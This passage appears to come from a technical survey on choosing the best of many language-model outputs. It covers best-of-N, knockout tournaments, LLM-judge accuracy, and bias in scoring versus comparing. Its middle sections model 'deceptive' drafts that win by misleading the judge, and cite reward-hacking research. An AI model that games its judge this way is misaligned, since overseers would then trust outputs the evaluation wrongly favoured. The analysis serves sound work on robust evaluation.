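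*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to soften selection by scalar score, covering the whole range from picking a candidate at random to best-of-N.

At equal pressure, the tournament format alone makes little difference. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) calculates the highest win rate any method can reach at a given pressure and finds that best-of-N almost reaches it. So a tournament that uses the same hidden scores can hardly beat best-of-N as measured by those scores. If it picks truly better candidates at equal pressure, the more likely reason is that its judge makes different mistakes.

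### What pairwise accuracy guarantees

The hidden scores in the bracket of eight order 21 of the 28 possible pairs correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 75%, yet the champion is only the fourth-best draft. Sriraman and Block ask how much a known accuracy can guarantee about the chosen candidate. Their pairwise win-rate error, ε, is the average disagreement between the score and the true value about which of two random candidates is better. A tie in the score or the true value, but not both, counts as half a disagreement. Without ties, ε is one minus pairwise accuracy. They measure success by the chance that the chosen candidate is truly better than a random one, with a tie counting as half a win.

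A simple inequality carries much of their proof. If selection makes no candidate more than M times as likely, the winner's true win rate differs from its win rate by score by at most Mε. For any way of choosing among N candidates, M is at most N. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N has a win rate of at most N/(N + 1) by its own score, and it reaches this value when there are no ties. Its true win rate is then at least

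N/(N + 1) − Nε.

For a judge with 99% accuracy, this floor is highest at nine candidates, where it is 81%. At 64 candidates it is 34%, below the 50% of a random choice. If accuracy is below about 92%, the floor is under 50% for every pool of two or more. It therefore doesn't guarantee that ForeCritic, whose accuracy is 79.4%, does better than a random choice, although the normal model predicts a substantial gain from the same accuracy. The normal model assumes that errors are spread regularly over all candidates, whereas the floor must also hold if they fall on the candidates most likely to win.

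A judge with high pairwise accuracy can still pick a bad winner most of the time when there are many candidates. Suppose one draft in a thousand is flawed and worse than every sound draft, but the judge ranks it above all of them and makes no other mistakes. The judge's pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. The winner is better than a random draft 88% of the time with eight candidates and 92% with 64, but only 36% with 1,024.

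Sriraman and Block's main theorem compares best-of-N with any other source of answers, π\*, such as a better language model. The only condition is that π\* produces nothing that the original model, π, could not produce. Write W for a true win rate against π. For every N, every true reward and every learned score, and up to a constant factor on the right,

W(π\*) − W(best-of-N) ≲ N ε ln(1/ε) + E_M(π\*‖π), where M = N / ln(1/ε).

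E_M is the average, over answers y drawn from π, of the amount by which π\*(y)/π(y) exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. It measures how much of π\*'s probability a search of limited size cannot reach. A larger pool shrinks this term but enlarges the other, which is the harm from the judge's errors.

A matching theorem limits every method that only draws candidates and looks up their scores. For any ε below one half, and any π that gives no single answer a positive probability, there are cases with a pairwise error of at most ε in which the method falls short of some π\* by at least a constant times the minimum over M of

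Mε + E_M(π\*‖π).

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the same limit applies to a tournament run on the same scores. The theorem does not cover a judge that reads two candidates together, because it may have information that the scores lack. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal, but they assumed a small squared error in the scores and measured the winner's average reward. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes the squared error without changing which candidate wins.

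They also propose a variant whose guarantee does not get worse as the pool grows. It draws N candidates and returns a random one from the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest scores. Its shortfall is at most a constant times

E_M(π\*‖π) + Mε + 1/N.

With 1,024 drafts and M = 8, the method picks at random from the top 128. About one draft in the pool is flawed, so the chance of choosing a flawed one drops from 64% to 0.8%, and the true win rate rises from 36% to about 93%. But the user has to choose M, and too small a value gives up quality the judge could have found.

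Win rates don't measure how bad the bad outcomes are. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss of average reward can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is small, whatever selection method is used. Suppose a flawed draft loses its user 10,000 points. On average, a random draft then loses 10 points and the winner from a pool of eight loses up to 80, even though the winner is truly better than a random draft 88% of the time.

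## How do a judge's errors add up over the rounds of a knockout?

Errors that are independent from match to match tend to cancel over the rounds of a knockout, but a systematic bias accumulates. A draft that wins one match by luck must get lucky again in the next, so the share of good drafts among the survivors rises as long as the judge is right more often than wrong. But a draft with a feature that the judge wrongly favours has the same advantage in every match. If a few such drafts are in the pool, enlarging the bracket improves the quality of the winner at first but eventually reduces it.

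### Luck that has to be repeated

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the standard model of fresh errors, in which the judge prefers one candidate to another with a fixed probability, whatever the outcomes of earlier comparisons. Under this model, a weak draft with a 30% chance in each match wins all six rounds of a 64-draft knockout only 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a draft picked at random. If the judge instead gives each draft a score and uses it in every match, one score that is too high can be enough to win the knockout. In the earlier bracket of eight, draft F's hidden score was nine points too high, which helped it against every opponent.

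A knockout also has an advantage unrelated to comparing drafts, because the judge reads the survivors more often. In a knockout of 64 drafts, it reads each finalist six times and half of the drafts only once, for a total of 126 readings. Best-of-64 with one grade per draft takes 64 readings, so a fair test against the knockout should give scalar grading about twice as many.

The extra readings make the winner much more likely to be correct. Suppose that 10% of 1,024 drafts are correct, that grading errors are normally distributed and independent each time a draft is graded, and that a correct draft gets a higher grade than an incorrect one 70% of the time. If the judge grades each draft once, the draft with the highest grade is correct 52% of the time. Averaging two grades for every draft, which takes about as many readings as a knockout, raises this to 74%. A knockout in which the judge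 regrades both drafts for each match raises it to 85%.

The knockout does best here because it uses its readings on drafts that are still in contention, but a scalar method can do that too. A program could grade all the drafts, keep the better half, grade those again and continue until one is left. After one round, 15.0% of its survivors would be correct, compared with 13.6% in the knockout. It could also average new grades with old ones, whereas a knockout keeps only the result of each match. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) describes an algorithm that finds the best of n elements with probability 2/3, using a number of noisy questions proportional to n, whether the answers are comparisons or values.

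More comparisons do not always make a language model's judgments more accurate. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), models graded texts by comparing them in a knockout. On one dataset of answers, the models' grades generally agreed better with experts' grades for texts that survived the first round than for texts eliminated in it. On a dataset of translations, the agreement was worse for survivors. Survivors may differ from early losers in other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of extra comparisons.

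### How the share of correct drafts grows

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about knockouts for problems with right and wrong answers. They assume that, on a given problem, the model that writes the answers produces a correct one with probability at least g, where g is above zero. They also assume that, for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, the judge picks the correct one in a single comparison with probability at least p, where p is above one half. This second assumption is demanding because even one pair on which the judge usually errs violates it.

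If the judge compares each pair K times and the majority decides, then

P(wrong winner) ≤ (1 − g)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(p − ½)²).

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct answer. The second comes from following any correct answer through the bracket, switching to its opponent if it loses to another correct answer. This path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and the final winner can be wrong only if the majority verdict is wrong in at least one of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, gives the exponential term for each match. With g at 10% and p at 70%, a pool of 64 candidates and 61 verdicts per match keep the bound below 5%.

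This bound is useless for large pools if K is fixed, because the second term grows with every round. The other theorem shows that a larger pool is enough by itself, even with a single verdict per match. Let x be the probability that a draft entering a given round is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both drafts are, or if exactly one is and the judge picks it. If the judge picks it with probability exactly p, the probability for the next round is

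x′ = x² + 2p × x(1 − x) = x + (2p − 1) × x(1 − x).

We can treat the two drafts in a match as independent because they come from separate parts of the bracket and share no earlier opponent. If the judge does better than p on some pairs, x grows at least this fast.

If 10% of the drafts are correct at the start and p is 0.7, the share of correct drafts rises to 13.6% after one round, 24% after three, 50% after six and 85% after ten. The share grows fastest in the middle, when correct and incorrect drafts meet most often. Near the end, each further round multiplies the remaining chance of failure by about 2(1 − p), or 0.6, so the chance of failure falls as a power of the pool size.

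Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for a sufficient pool size. For N a power of two and a tolerated failure rate δ below one half, it is enough that

log₂ N ≥ ln(max{1/(2g), 1}) / ln(½ + p) + ln(1/(2δ)) / (−ln(3/2 − p)),

where p is now the accuracy of the majority verdict. The first fraction is a number of rounds that brings the share up to one half, and the second a number that brings failure down to δ. The formula is cautious. With the same g and p and δ at 5%, it gives 20 rounds, or about a million drafts, while the recursion already reaches 96% with 8,192. Repeated verdicts reduce the number of drafts needed. If the majority of five decides each match, p rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and 64 drafts give a correct winner 84% of the time, nearly as often as 1,024 drafts with one verdict per match.

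The recursion also covers some repeatable errors. Two drafts never meet twice in a knockout, so with one verdict per match, it doesn't matter whether the judge would repeat a mistake. Suppose the judge is permanently wrong about 30% of pairs, scattered at random. The knockout then picks the correct winner as often as it would with fresh errors at the same rate, even though the theorems' assumption fails for those pairs. The result of a single-verdict knockout does depend on whether the mistakes on different pairs favour the same drafts.

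### How much luck the champion carries

Counting undeserved wins shows how much the champion's success depends on the judge's mistakes. In the example with 10% correct drafts and a judge accuracy of 70%, a win is undeserved when an incorrect draft beats a correct one. This can happen in any round, but an incorrect draft that wins this way usually loses later.

In a knockout of 1,024 drafts, an incorrect champion has on average about three undeserved wins in its ten matches. Only 15% of champions are incorrect, so the average over all champions is 0.46 undeserved wins. This average rises from 0.20 for a pool of eight to a peak of 0.54 for 256, then falls to 0.22 for 8,192 and approaches zero as the pool grows further. Under scalar selection with normal errors and one grade per draft, the error in the winner's score instead keeps growing with the pool.

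A knockout with fresh errors has a winner's curse in this sense, but the curse fades in large pools if the judge is right more often than wrong about every pair, or at least about the pairs that meet.

### The best draft usually loses somewhere

Although the winner improves with the pool, the chance that the single best draft wins gets smaller. Lee and colleagues prove what they call knockout compounding. If the best of N = 2ᵐ candidates wins each match with probability p, given that it has survived so far, it wins the knockout with probability

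pᵐ = N^(log₂ p).

With p at 0.7, this gives the last column of the following table. The middle column comes from the recursion.

| Pool size | Winner is correct | Best draft wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 34% |
| 64 | 50% | 12% |
| 1,024 | 85% | 2.8% |

The best draft must win every match, so each round multiplies its chance by 0.7, but for the final winner to be correct, only one of the correct drafts has to survive. A pool of 1,024 has about 102 correct drafts, so if one loses to an incorrect draft in the first round, another can still win the knockout. When two correct drafts meet, a correct one always advances. Guan and Du give the same reason for why redrawing the bracket changed their average results little. Their judge picked the correct answer in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect answer.

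Lee and colleagues call their lemma an idealization, because p must be the accuracy against the opponents that the best draft actually meets. Later opponents have won matches themselves and are therefore harder to beat. In *Random Knockout Tournaments*, Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016) turn this into an upper limit, assuming random pairings and verdicts that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A candidate's chance of winning the tournament is at most what it would be if it won each match with its average win rate against the whole field. Even a draft that wins 90% of its matches against random opponents can therefore win at most 53% of knockouts with 64 drafts and 35% of those with 1,024. Adler and colleagues also prove that the strongest candidate's chance of winning is at least its share of the total strength in the field.

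Losing the best draft matters more when it is much better than the next ones. The recursion can also be used to calculate how often the champion comes from any top fraction of the pool. If the judge has a 30% chance of picking the worse draft in each comparison, the champion of 1,024 drafts comes from the best tenth 85% of the time, from the best hundredth 24% of the time, and is the very best 2.8% of the time. This does no harm for a mathematics problem with many correct answers, but it matters a lot for a research idea or a design where one candidate is far better than all the others. A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic in that second case, since a judge should notice a large difference more reliably than a small one.

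### A tilt grows by the same formula

The recursion also works if x is the share of any other group whose members beat drafts outside it with a fixed probability, including a group that wins by misleading the judge. In a preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the judge chose between pairs of solutions on grounds other than correctness. If some feature of a draft wins over the judge in this way, the share of drafts with that feature grows each round, as the share of correct drafts does.

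Suppose 1% of drafts are deceptive, meaning they are worse than the rest but beat them in 80% of matches. The table shows how often a deceptive draft wins the knockout. The last column shows how often one wins under scalar selection when the judge scores every deceptive draft above every non-deceptive one.

| Pool size | Knockout, 80% of matches | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 8% |
| 64 | 15% | 47% |
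| 1,024 | 62% | over 99.99% |

Random verdicts slow the spread. If a group's members beat outsiders with probability b, its share grows in each round by a factor of 1 + (2b − 1)(1 − x), which is at most 2b. With a fixed ranking, b is 1 and a rare group can double in every round. After all rounds of a knockout, the group's share is at most

(2b)ᵐ = N^(1 + log₂ b)

times as large as at the start. For b at 0.8 and 1,024 drafts, this limit is 110, compared with the general limit of 1,024 for any way of choosing from such a pool. The limit applies to excellent drafts as well as to deceptive ones. Computer scientists who work on genetic algorithms know a similar effect. In a simulation in *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008), a single superior solution spreads by winning small tournaments on a grid, and it takes longer to fill the grid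 if the worse competitor wins more often.

A judge's slight bias towards a feature can be nearly harmless when the feature is rare and still matter when it is common. Suppose the judge picks the draft with the feature in 55% of matches against drafts without it. If 1% of drafts have the feature, at most 2.6% of winners will have it in knockouts of 1,024 drafts. But if the feature is sounding confident and half of the drafts have it, 65% of winners will sound confident in knockouts of 64 drafts and 73% in knockouts of 1,024.

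The fixed ranking in the table is an extreme case because it has no noise, so an ordinary draft never outscores a deceptive one. Suppose instead that a scalar judge grades each draft once, with normally distributed errors, and gives the deceptive draft the higher grade in 80% of mixed pairs. The top-graded draft is then deceptive about 9% of the time with 64 drafts and 22% with 1,024. Both figures are lower than the knockout's 15% and 62%, even though both judges favour deceptive drafts equally often in a single comparison.

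The knockout does worse here for the same reason it did better with correct drafts. When each draft gets only one grade, chance decides much of the outcome, so some ordinary drafts get very high grades and beat the deceptive ones. In a knockout, each match has new noise, which averages out and leaves the judge's average preference. That helps when the preference tracks quality but does harm when it doesn't. With 1% deceptive drafts, the knockout's champion has an average of 0.12 undeserved wins in a pool of eight, 0.89 in a pool of 64 and 5.6 in a pool of 1,024.

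### When good and deceptive drafts compete

A real pool may contain drafts that deserve to win as well as drafts that mislead the judge. Suppose 10% of drafts are good, 1% are deceptive and the other 89% are ordinary, with deceptive drafts the worst of the three. Good drafts beat ordinary ones with probability 0.8, and deceptive drafts beat both other types with probability 0.8. Write x for the share of good drafts and d for the share of deceptive ones. Then each round changes them to

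x′ = x × (1.6 − 0.6x − 1.2d) and d′ = d × (1.6 − 0.6d).

For comparison, suppose fixed scores rank the three types in the same order, with deceptive drafts highest, good drafts next and ordinary drafts lowest. A good draft then wins exactly when the pool contains at least one good draft and no deceptive ones, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.89ᴺ.

| Pool size | Good winner, knockout | Deceptive winner, knockout | Good winner, fixed scores | Deceptive winner, fixed scores |
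|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 4% | 53% | 8% |
| 32 | 56% | 10% | 70% | 28% |
| 64 | 64% | 15% | 53% | 47% |
| 128 | 66% | 23% | 28% | 72% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 62% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Overoptimization occurs both with fixed scores and in the knockout, but in the knockout it begins with more drafts and is more gradual. There, the chance of a good winner peaks at 66% with 128 drafts and falls to 37% with 1,024. With fixed scores, the chance peaks at 72.5% with 23 drafts and then falls toward zero.

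The judge's bias toward deceptive drafts has little effect at first, because good drafts are ten times as common as deceptive ones and both mostly meet ordinary drafts, against which they do equally well. In the first round, the judge picks the better draft in 74% of matches between different types. As ordinary drafts are eliminated, good drafts meet deceptive ones more often. By the eighth round, the judge is right in only 37% of matches between different types, although its bias has not changed. Measuring accuracy on random pairs from the original pool would not reveal this problem, since so few of those pairs include a deceptive draft.

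Noise delays the decline but also lowers the peak. It slows the removal of ordinary drafts more than it slows the rise of deceptive ones. With fixed scores, once ordinary drafts are 10% of the survivors, their share falls to 1% in the next round, because an ordinary draft advances only if it meets another one. In the noisy knockout, some ordinary drafts beat better opponents, so their share falls only to 4.6%. A rare deceptive group still grows 1.6-fold per round, rather than doubling as it would with fixed scores.

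The lower peak remains whether the judge is more or less noisy. If verdicts follow the judge's ranking of the three types 90% of the time, the chance of a good winner peaks at 68% with 32 drafts. If they follow it 70% of the time, the chance peaks at 63% with 1,024 drafts.

A user who knew the best pool size for each method would do better with fixed scores. With 14 drafts, the highest-scoring one is good 67% of the time and deceptive 13% of the time. The knockout needs 128 drafts for nearly the same chance of a good winner, and 23% of its winners are deceptive. But users rarely know the best pool size, and choosing one that is much too large does less harm with the knockout. With 128 drafts, the knockout picks a good one more than twice as often as fixed scores do.

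### What the judge's own favourite costs to find

In the simplest model of finding the best of n elements through noisy comparisons, the judge reverses each verdict with the same probability. An obvious method compares the current leader with each newcomer, repeating every comparison until the chance of a mistake is at most δ/(n − 1). This keeps the total risk at or below δ, but the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n log(n/δ). *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) describes a tournament that needs a number proportional to n log(1/δ), so the number per element no longer rises with n. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the expected number of comparisons in this model.

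A tournament can save comparisons because it has few matches in its late rounds. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues use this in a more general setting, where the error rate may differ from pair to pair. Their algorithm, which Falahatgar and colleagues (2017) present in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, is a knockout that repeats comparisons more often in later rounds. It returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a candidate that would beat the best one with probability at least ½ − ε. The number of comparisons is at most a constant times

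(n/ε²) × log(1/δ),

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires independent verdicts and an underlying ranking. Write q(i, j) for the amount by which i's chance of beating j exceeds one half. For any three candidates with i ranked above j and j above k, Falahatgar and colleagues assume that

- q(i, k) ≥ max{q(i, j), q(j, k)}, which they call strong stochastic transitivity
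- q(i, k) ≤ q(i, j) + q(j, k), the stochastic triangle inequality.

The first condition means that a wider gap in the ranking never makes a match closer. The second prevents two small advantages from combining into a much larger one, so the losses from each round can be added up. In round i, the algorithm allows the best remaining candidate to be replaced by one weaker by at most cε/2^(i/3), where c = 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 0.26. These allowances add up to at most ε over any number of rounds. The permitted risk of failure in round i is δ/2ⁱ, which adds up to at most δ.

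Each round's stricter error allowance requires about 1.6 times as many verdicts per match as the round before. The number of matches halves each round, so each later round eventually needs about four-fifths as many verdicts in all as the one before it. The total number of verdicts therefore stays proportional to n.

The constant factor is large. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, the algorithm may use up to about 17,000 verdicts on a single pair in the first round. It stops much earlier when one candidate is clearly ahead, and in simulations with up to 500 elements it needed fewer comparisons than the rival methods. Falahatgar and colleagues also tested it on ten elements under the Mallows model, which violates the triangle inequality. It returned the top element in every run except at the hardest setting, where it returned the second-best in 10 of 100 runs.

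"Best" in these results means highest in the ranking that the judge's verdicts follow on average. The pool of good, ordinary and deceptive drafts satisfies both conditions, and deceptive drafts rank highest. A good draft beats a deceptive one with probability 0.2, so it does not count as near-best for any ε below 0.3. With such an ε, if the pool contains a deceptive draft, the algorithm returns a deceptive one with probability at least 1 − δ. Chen and colleagues' theorems do not apply to this pool, because the judge is usually wrong when a good draft meets a deceptive one. They consider their assumption fragile for this reason and also analyse a league, which can tolerate some such pairs.

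## Does seeing two candidates side by side make a judge more accurate or easier to mislead?

It can do both. A language model that compares two ordinary answers usually picks the better one, even when it would have given both the same score. If the worse answer looks good on the surface, comparing them can make the judge more likely to choose it, although this harm shrinks as judges improve. The knockout calculations took the judge's accuracy as given, but that accuracy depends partly on whether the program asks for scores or comparisons.

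### What judges lose when their scores tie

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The scores, from 0 to 100, had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores. Yet picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved. Landesberg calls this share "recovery".

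The correlation overstates how well the judge chooses because it mixes answers to different questions. Some questions get good answers from every model, and a judge can notice this without knowing which answer to a particular question is best. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. In the normal model, the gain is proportional to this within-question correlation, so recovery should equal it. The two were close for five judges that Landesberg tested on a sample of 500 questions. The best, GPT-5.2, had a within-question correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, while the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, had 0.23 and 18.6%.

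GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave both candidates the same score in 67% of pairs, so the choice between them was random. Landesberg therefore had it compare 7,000 pairs directly and allowed it to call a tie.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
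| Recovery in a choice between two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs with equal scores. In 3,662 of these pairs, the reference favoured one answer, and the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. A program that kept the scores and used comparisons only to break ties would have been right in roughly 77% of pairs, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from 60.5% to 80.6%.

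A finer score might not have achieved the same result. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 questions, which cut the share of questions with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Comparing answers side by side therefore seems to give the judge information it does not use when it scores them separately.

Newer judges also lose accuracy to ties when they give scores. In one experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash judged written descriptions of simulated moon landings. Their scores from 0 to 10 ordered 55% to 57% of pairs correctly, counting each tie as half correct, while their direct comparisons were correct for 65% to 66%. About half of the pairs had equal scores. The stronger version was slightly worse at scoring because it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9. When two landings were almost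 equally good, both judges were close to chance with either method.

### Comparisons that did not help

Landesberg also ran a complete round robin among four answers, and pairwise comparison did worse than scoring. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery fell from 26.2% with scoring to 12.3% with comparison, although the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-5, it fell from 79.8% to 68.6%.

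These tests were small, with 100 questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. In the main experiment, which had 5,000 questions, the 95% interval for recovery extended about 2 points either way. If the spread is similar, it would extend about 16 points either way with 100 questions and 25 with 40. Recovery by GPT-5's scores also differed greatly, at 21.0% in the main experiment and 79.8% in the small test. The reversal may be due to chance, but it makes it unclear whether the large gain seen when choosing between two answers also occurs when choosing among four.

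A larger study also favoured scores. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges assess 15,406 answers, about four per question, in five formats. They checked how often each format chose an answer that GPT-4 had given the top score. A random choice would have done so 36% of the time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B as judges, scoring from 0 to 100 chose such an answer 61% to 62% of the time, and a round robin of comparisons did so 54% of the time. With the weaker Nemotron judge, scoring did so 54% of the time and the round robin 38%.

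Part of this difference comes from the order of the answers. The program showed each pair only once, with the earlier-listed answer first. DeepSeek favoured the second position and chose the last of four answers 45% of the time, while Nemotron favoured the first position and chose the first-listed answer 67% of the time. A judge with no position bias would have chosen each about 25% of the time. A fairer test would show every pair in both orders, as many other studies do.

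Scores and comparisons can also rank a whole set about equally well. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The model's ratings from 1 to 10 had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human reviewers' scores. Its pairwise comparisons, combined into Elo ratings, reached 0.41 but required five times as many calls to the model.

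Even so, ratings and comparisons may not be equally useful for picking a winner. In Huang and Zhou's test, 87 papers shared the highest rating, so choosing a single winner by rating would have meant picking at random from more than a third of the set. The comparisons did separate these papers, but the overall correlation did not improve, so the extra distinctions may have carried little information, or other errors may have cancelled their benefit.

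### Irrelevant features that scores ignore

Allowing ties also helps when two answers differ only in something that should not matter. A tie is then the correct verdict, and a judge that must pick a winner will do so for an irrelevant reason. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. One answer in each pair had been rewritten to be more assertive, more verbose or more flattering. When scoring the answers separately, four judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When comparing them side by side, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the instructions allowed it.

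Tripathi and colleagues then used ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. They noted which answer in each pair a judge preferred, rewrote the other one in the same three ways without changing its facts, and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side, and about 9% of the time when they scored them separately. The difference was similar for all three kinds of rewriting, and the two judges with 70 billion parameters or more were no harder to mislead on average than the two with 3 billion.

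Tripathi and colleagues conclude that absolute scores are more robust, and Landesberg's findings seem to point the other way, but the two studies measured different things. Landesberg checked whether the judge chose the better answer. Tripathi and colleagues checked whether a change of style altered the judge's choice, without measuring which MT-Bench answer was better. A switch in 35% of pairs doesn't mean that 35% of the choices became wrong, because if two answers are equally good, choosing the more confident one does no immediate harm.

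Scores may seem robust partly because they are less sensitive. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested language models that judge recorded speech. One judge's scores showed no difference between recordings and louder versions of them, but in direct comparisons it preferred the louder version 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Its scores were too coarse to reveal this preference. Similarly, Yagubyan found that two judges of text often had a clear favourite between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Both answers averaged above 9, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate them.

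### How much of the 35% and 9% comes from ties

A coarse scale can produce such a gap even if the judge is equally biased in both formats. Suppose rewriting an answer in a confident tone adds half a point to the judge's impression of it. In each pair, the weaker answer is rewritten this way, having originally trailed by between 0 and 1.4 points, with every distance equally likely. In a comparison, the judge switches to the rewritten answer if it trailed by less than half a point, which happens in 36% of pairs. If the judge instead rounds its impressions to whole-number scores, the rewritten answer scores higher in only 9% of pairs, because rounding turns most of these reversals into ties.

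The switching rate also leaves out answers that move from a lower score to a tie, although a program that breaks ties at random will now choose them half the time. In this example, the confident tone raises the rewritten answer's chance of selection by 22 percentage points under scoring (from 18% to 40%) and by 36 points under comparison (from 0% to 36%). The difference between those increases is much smaller than the difference between the switching rates of 9% and 36%.

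The example uses invented numbers that fit the measured rates, so it shows only that equal bias could explain them. That explanation also depends on whether Tripathi and colleagues rounded the scores before counting switches. They calculated each score as an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. Two such averages would almost never be equal, so the many ties they report presumably come from rounded scores. But if they counted switches using unrounded averages, rounding cannot explain the 9%, and the scores really were harder to sway.

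One of their experiments does show that scoring is more robust in a way that ties cannot explain. The judge had to rank an answer that followed three formatting instructions above one that broke some of them. It did this well in both formats until the researchers made the worse answer sound more assertive. Comparisons then became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. Ties did not count as correct, so the judge must still have usually given the better answer a higher score.

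### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

The claim that comparing amplifies bias is older. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested it on ordinary and misleading pairs of answers. The ordinary pairs were the 358 in the chat section of RewardBench, and the misleading ones were the 319 in the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks polished but fails to do what the user asked. Both tests used probability-weighted scores, which make exact ties rare. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge favoured the better answer.

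| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 88 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92 | 96 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 96 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 94 | 88 | 86 |

Every judge was more accurate on ordinary pairs when it compared the two answers than when it scored them separately, and less accurate on misleading pairs. Few of the separate scores can have tied, so comparing must change the judge's errors as well as force it to decide. The results of Landesberg and of Tripathi and colleagues are therefore compatible, because Landesberg used mostly ordinary answers and Tripathi and colleagues planted misleading features.

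Ties probably still account for much of the advantage of comparing in some experiments. On MT-Bench pairs, where Jeong and colleagues used the judge's whole-number scores and allowed ties, GPT-4o agreed with people 52% of the time when scoring and 69% when comparing. That 17-point gap is much larger than the 4 points it gained from comparing on RewardBench, where they used weighted scores, although the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways.

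GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared misleading pairs of answers. Jeong and colleagues asked it to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, GPT-3.5 had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

How the judge examines the answers seems to matter. When GPT-3.5 analysed each answer without seeing the other and then compared the two using those analyses, it was right in 54% of misleading pairs. It was right in only 38% when it could see both answers while writing the separate analyses. This suggests that seeing the rival answer during analysis leads the judge to overlook or excuse faults. GPT-4o was right in 86% of pairs with either procedure, so the effect may be limited to weaker judges.

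Comparisons can also contradict each other in ways that fixed scores cannot. Tripathi and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of their samples. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did so in 7.6%. At least some of these judges' verdicts therefore did not follow from a single hidden score per answer.

### Do newer judges still fall for style?

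The harm from comparing misleading pairs shrank from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 2 points, or six of the 319 pairs, with GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues tested only judges from 2024 or earlier. The 35% figure is for Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and it may be much too high for the best judges of late 2026.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested fifteen judges, some of them newer. They built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements, and the number of each determined an answer's quality. Some answers also had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. The judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers estimated how strongly each judge favoured the answers with extra clauses. They also ranked each pool by the judge's comparisons and counted how many of the five best answers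 ranked at the top.

| Judge | Estimated preference for elaboration | Share of the five best answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% |

The cheap judges strongly preferred elaboration and missed many of the best answers, whereas the strongest judges showed almost no such preference. The evidence on the strongest judges is limited, because Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on only one pool and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three each. The pools may also have been too easy to reveal a weak bias, because an answer with false statements is clearly worse than one without.

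The estimates are useful for ranking judges by how strongly they prefer elaboration, but not for measuring the size of that preference, because comparisons alone cannot fully separate it from differences in quality. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini implies that it would choose the elaborated answer in 73% of pairs with equal content, but in a separate test with such pairs it did so every time.

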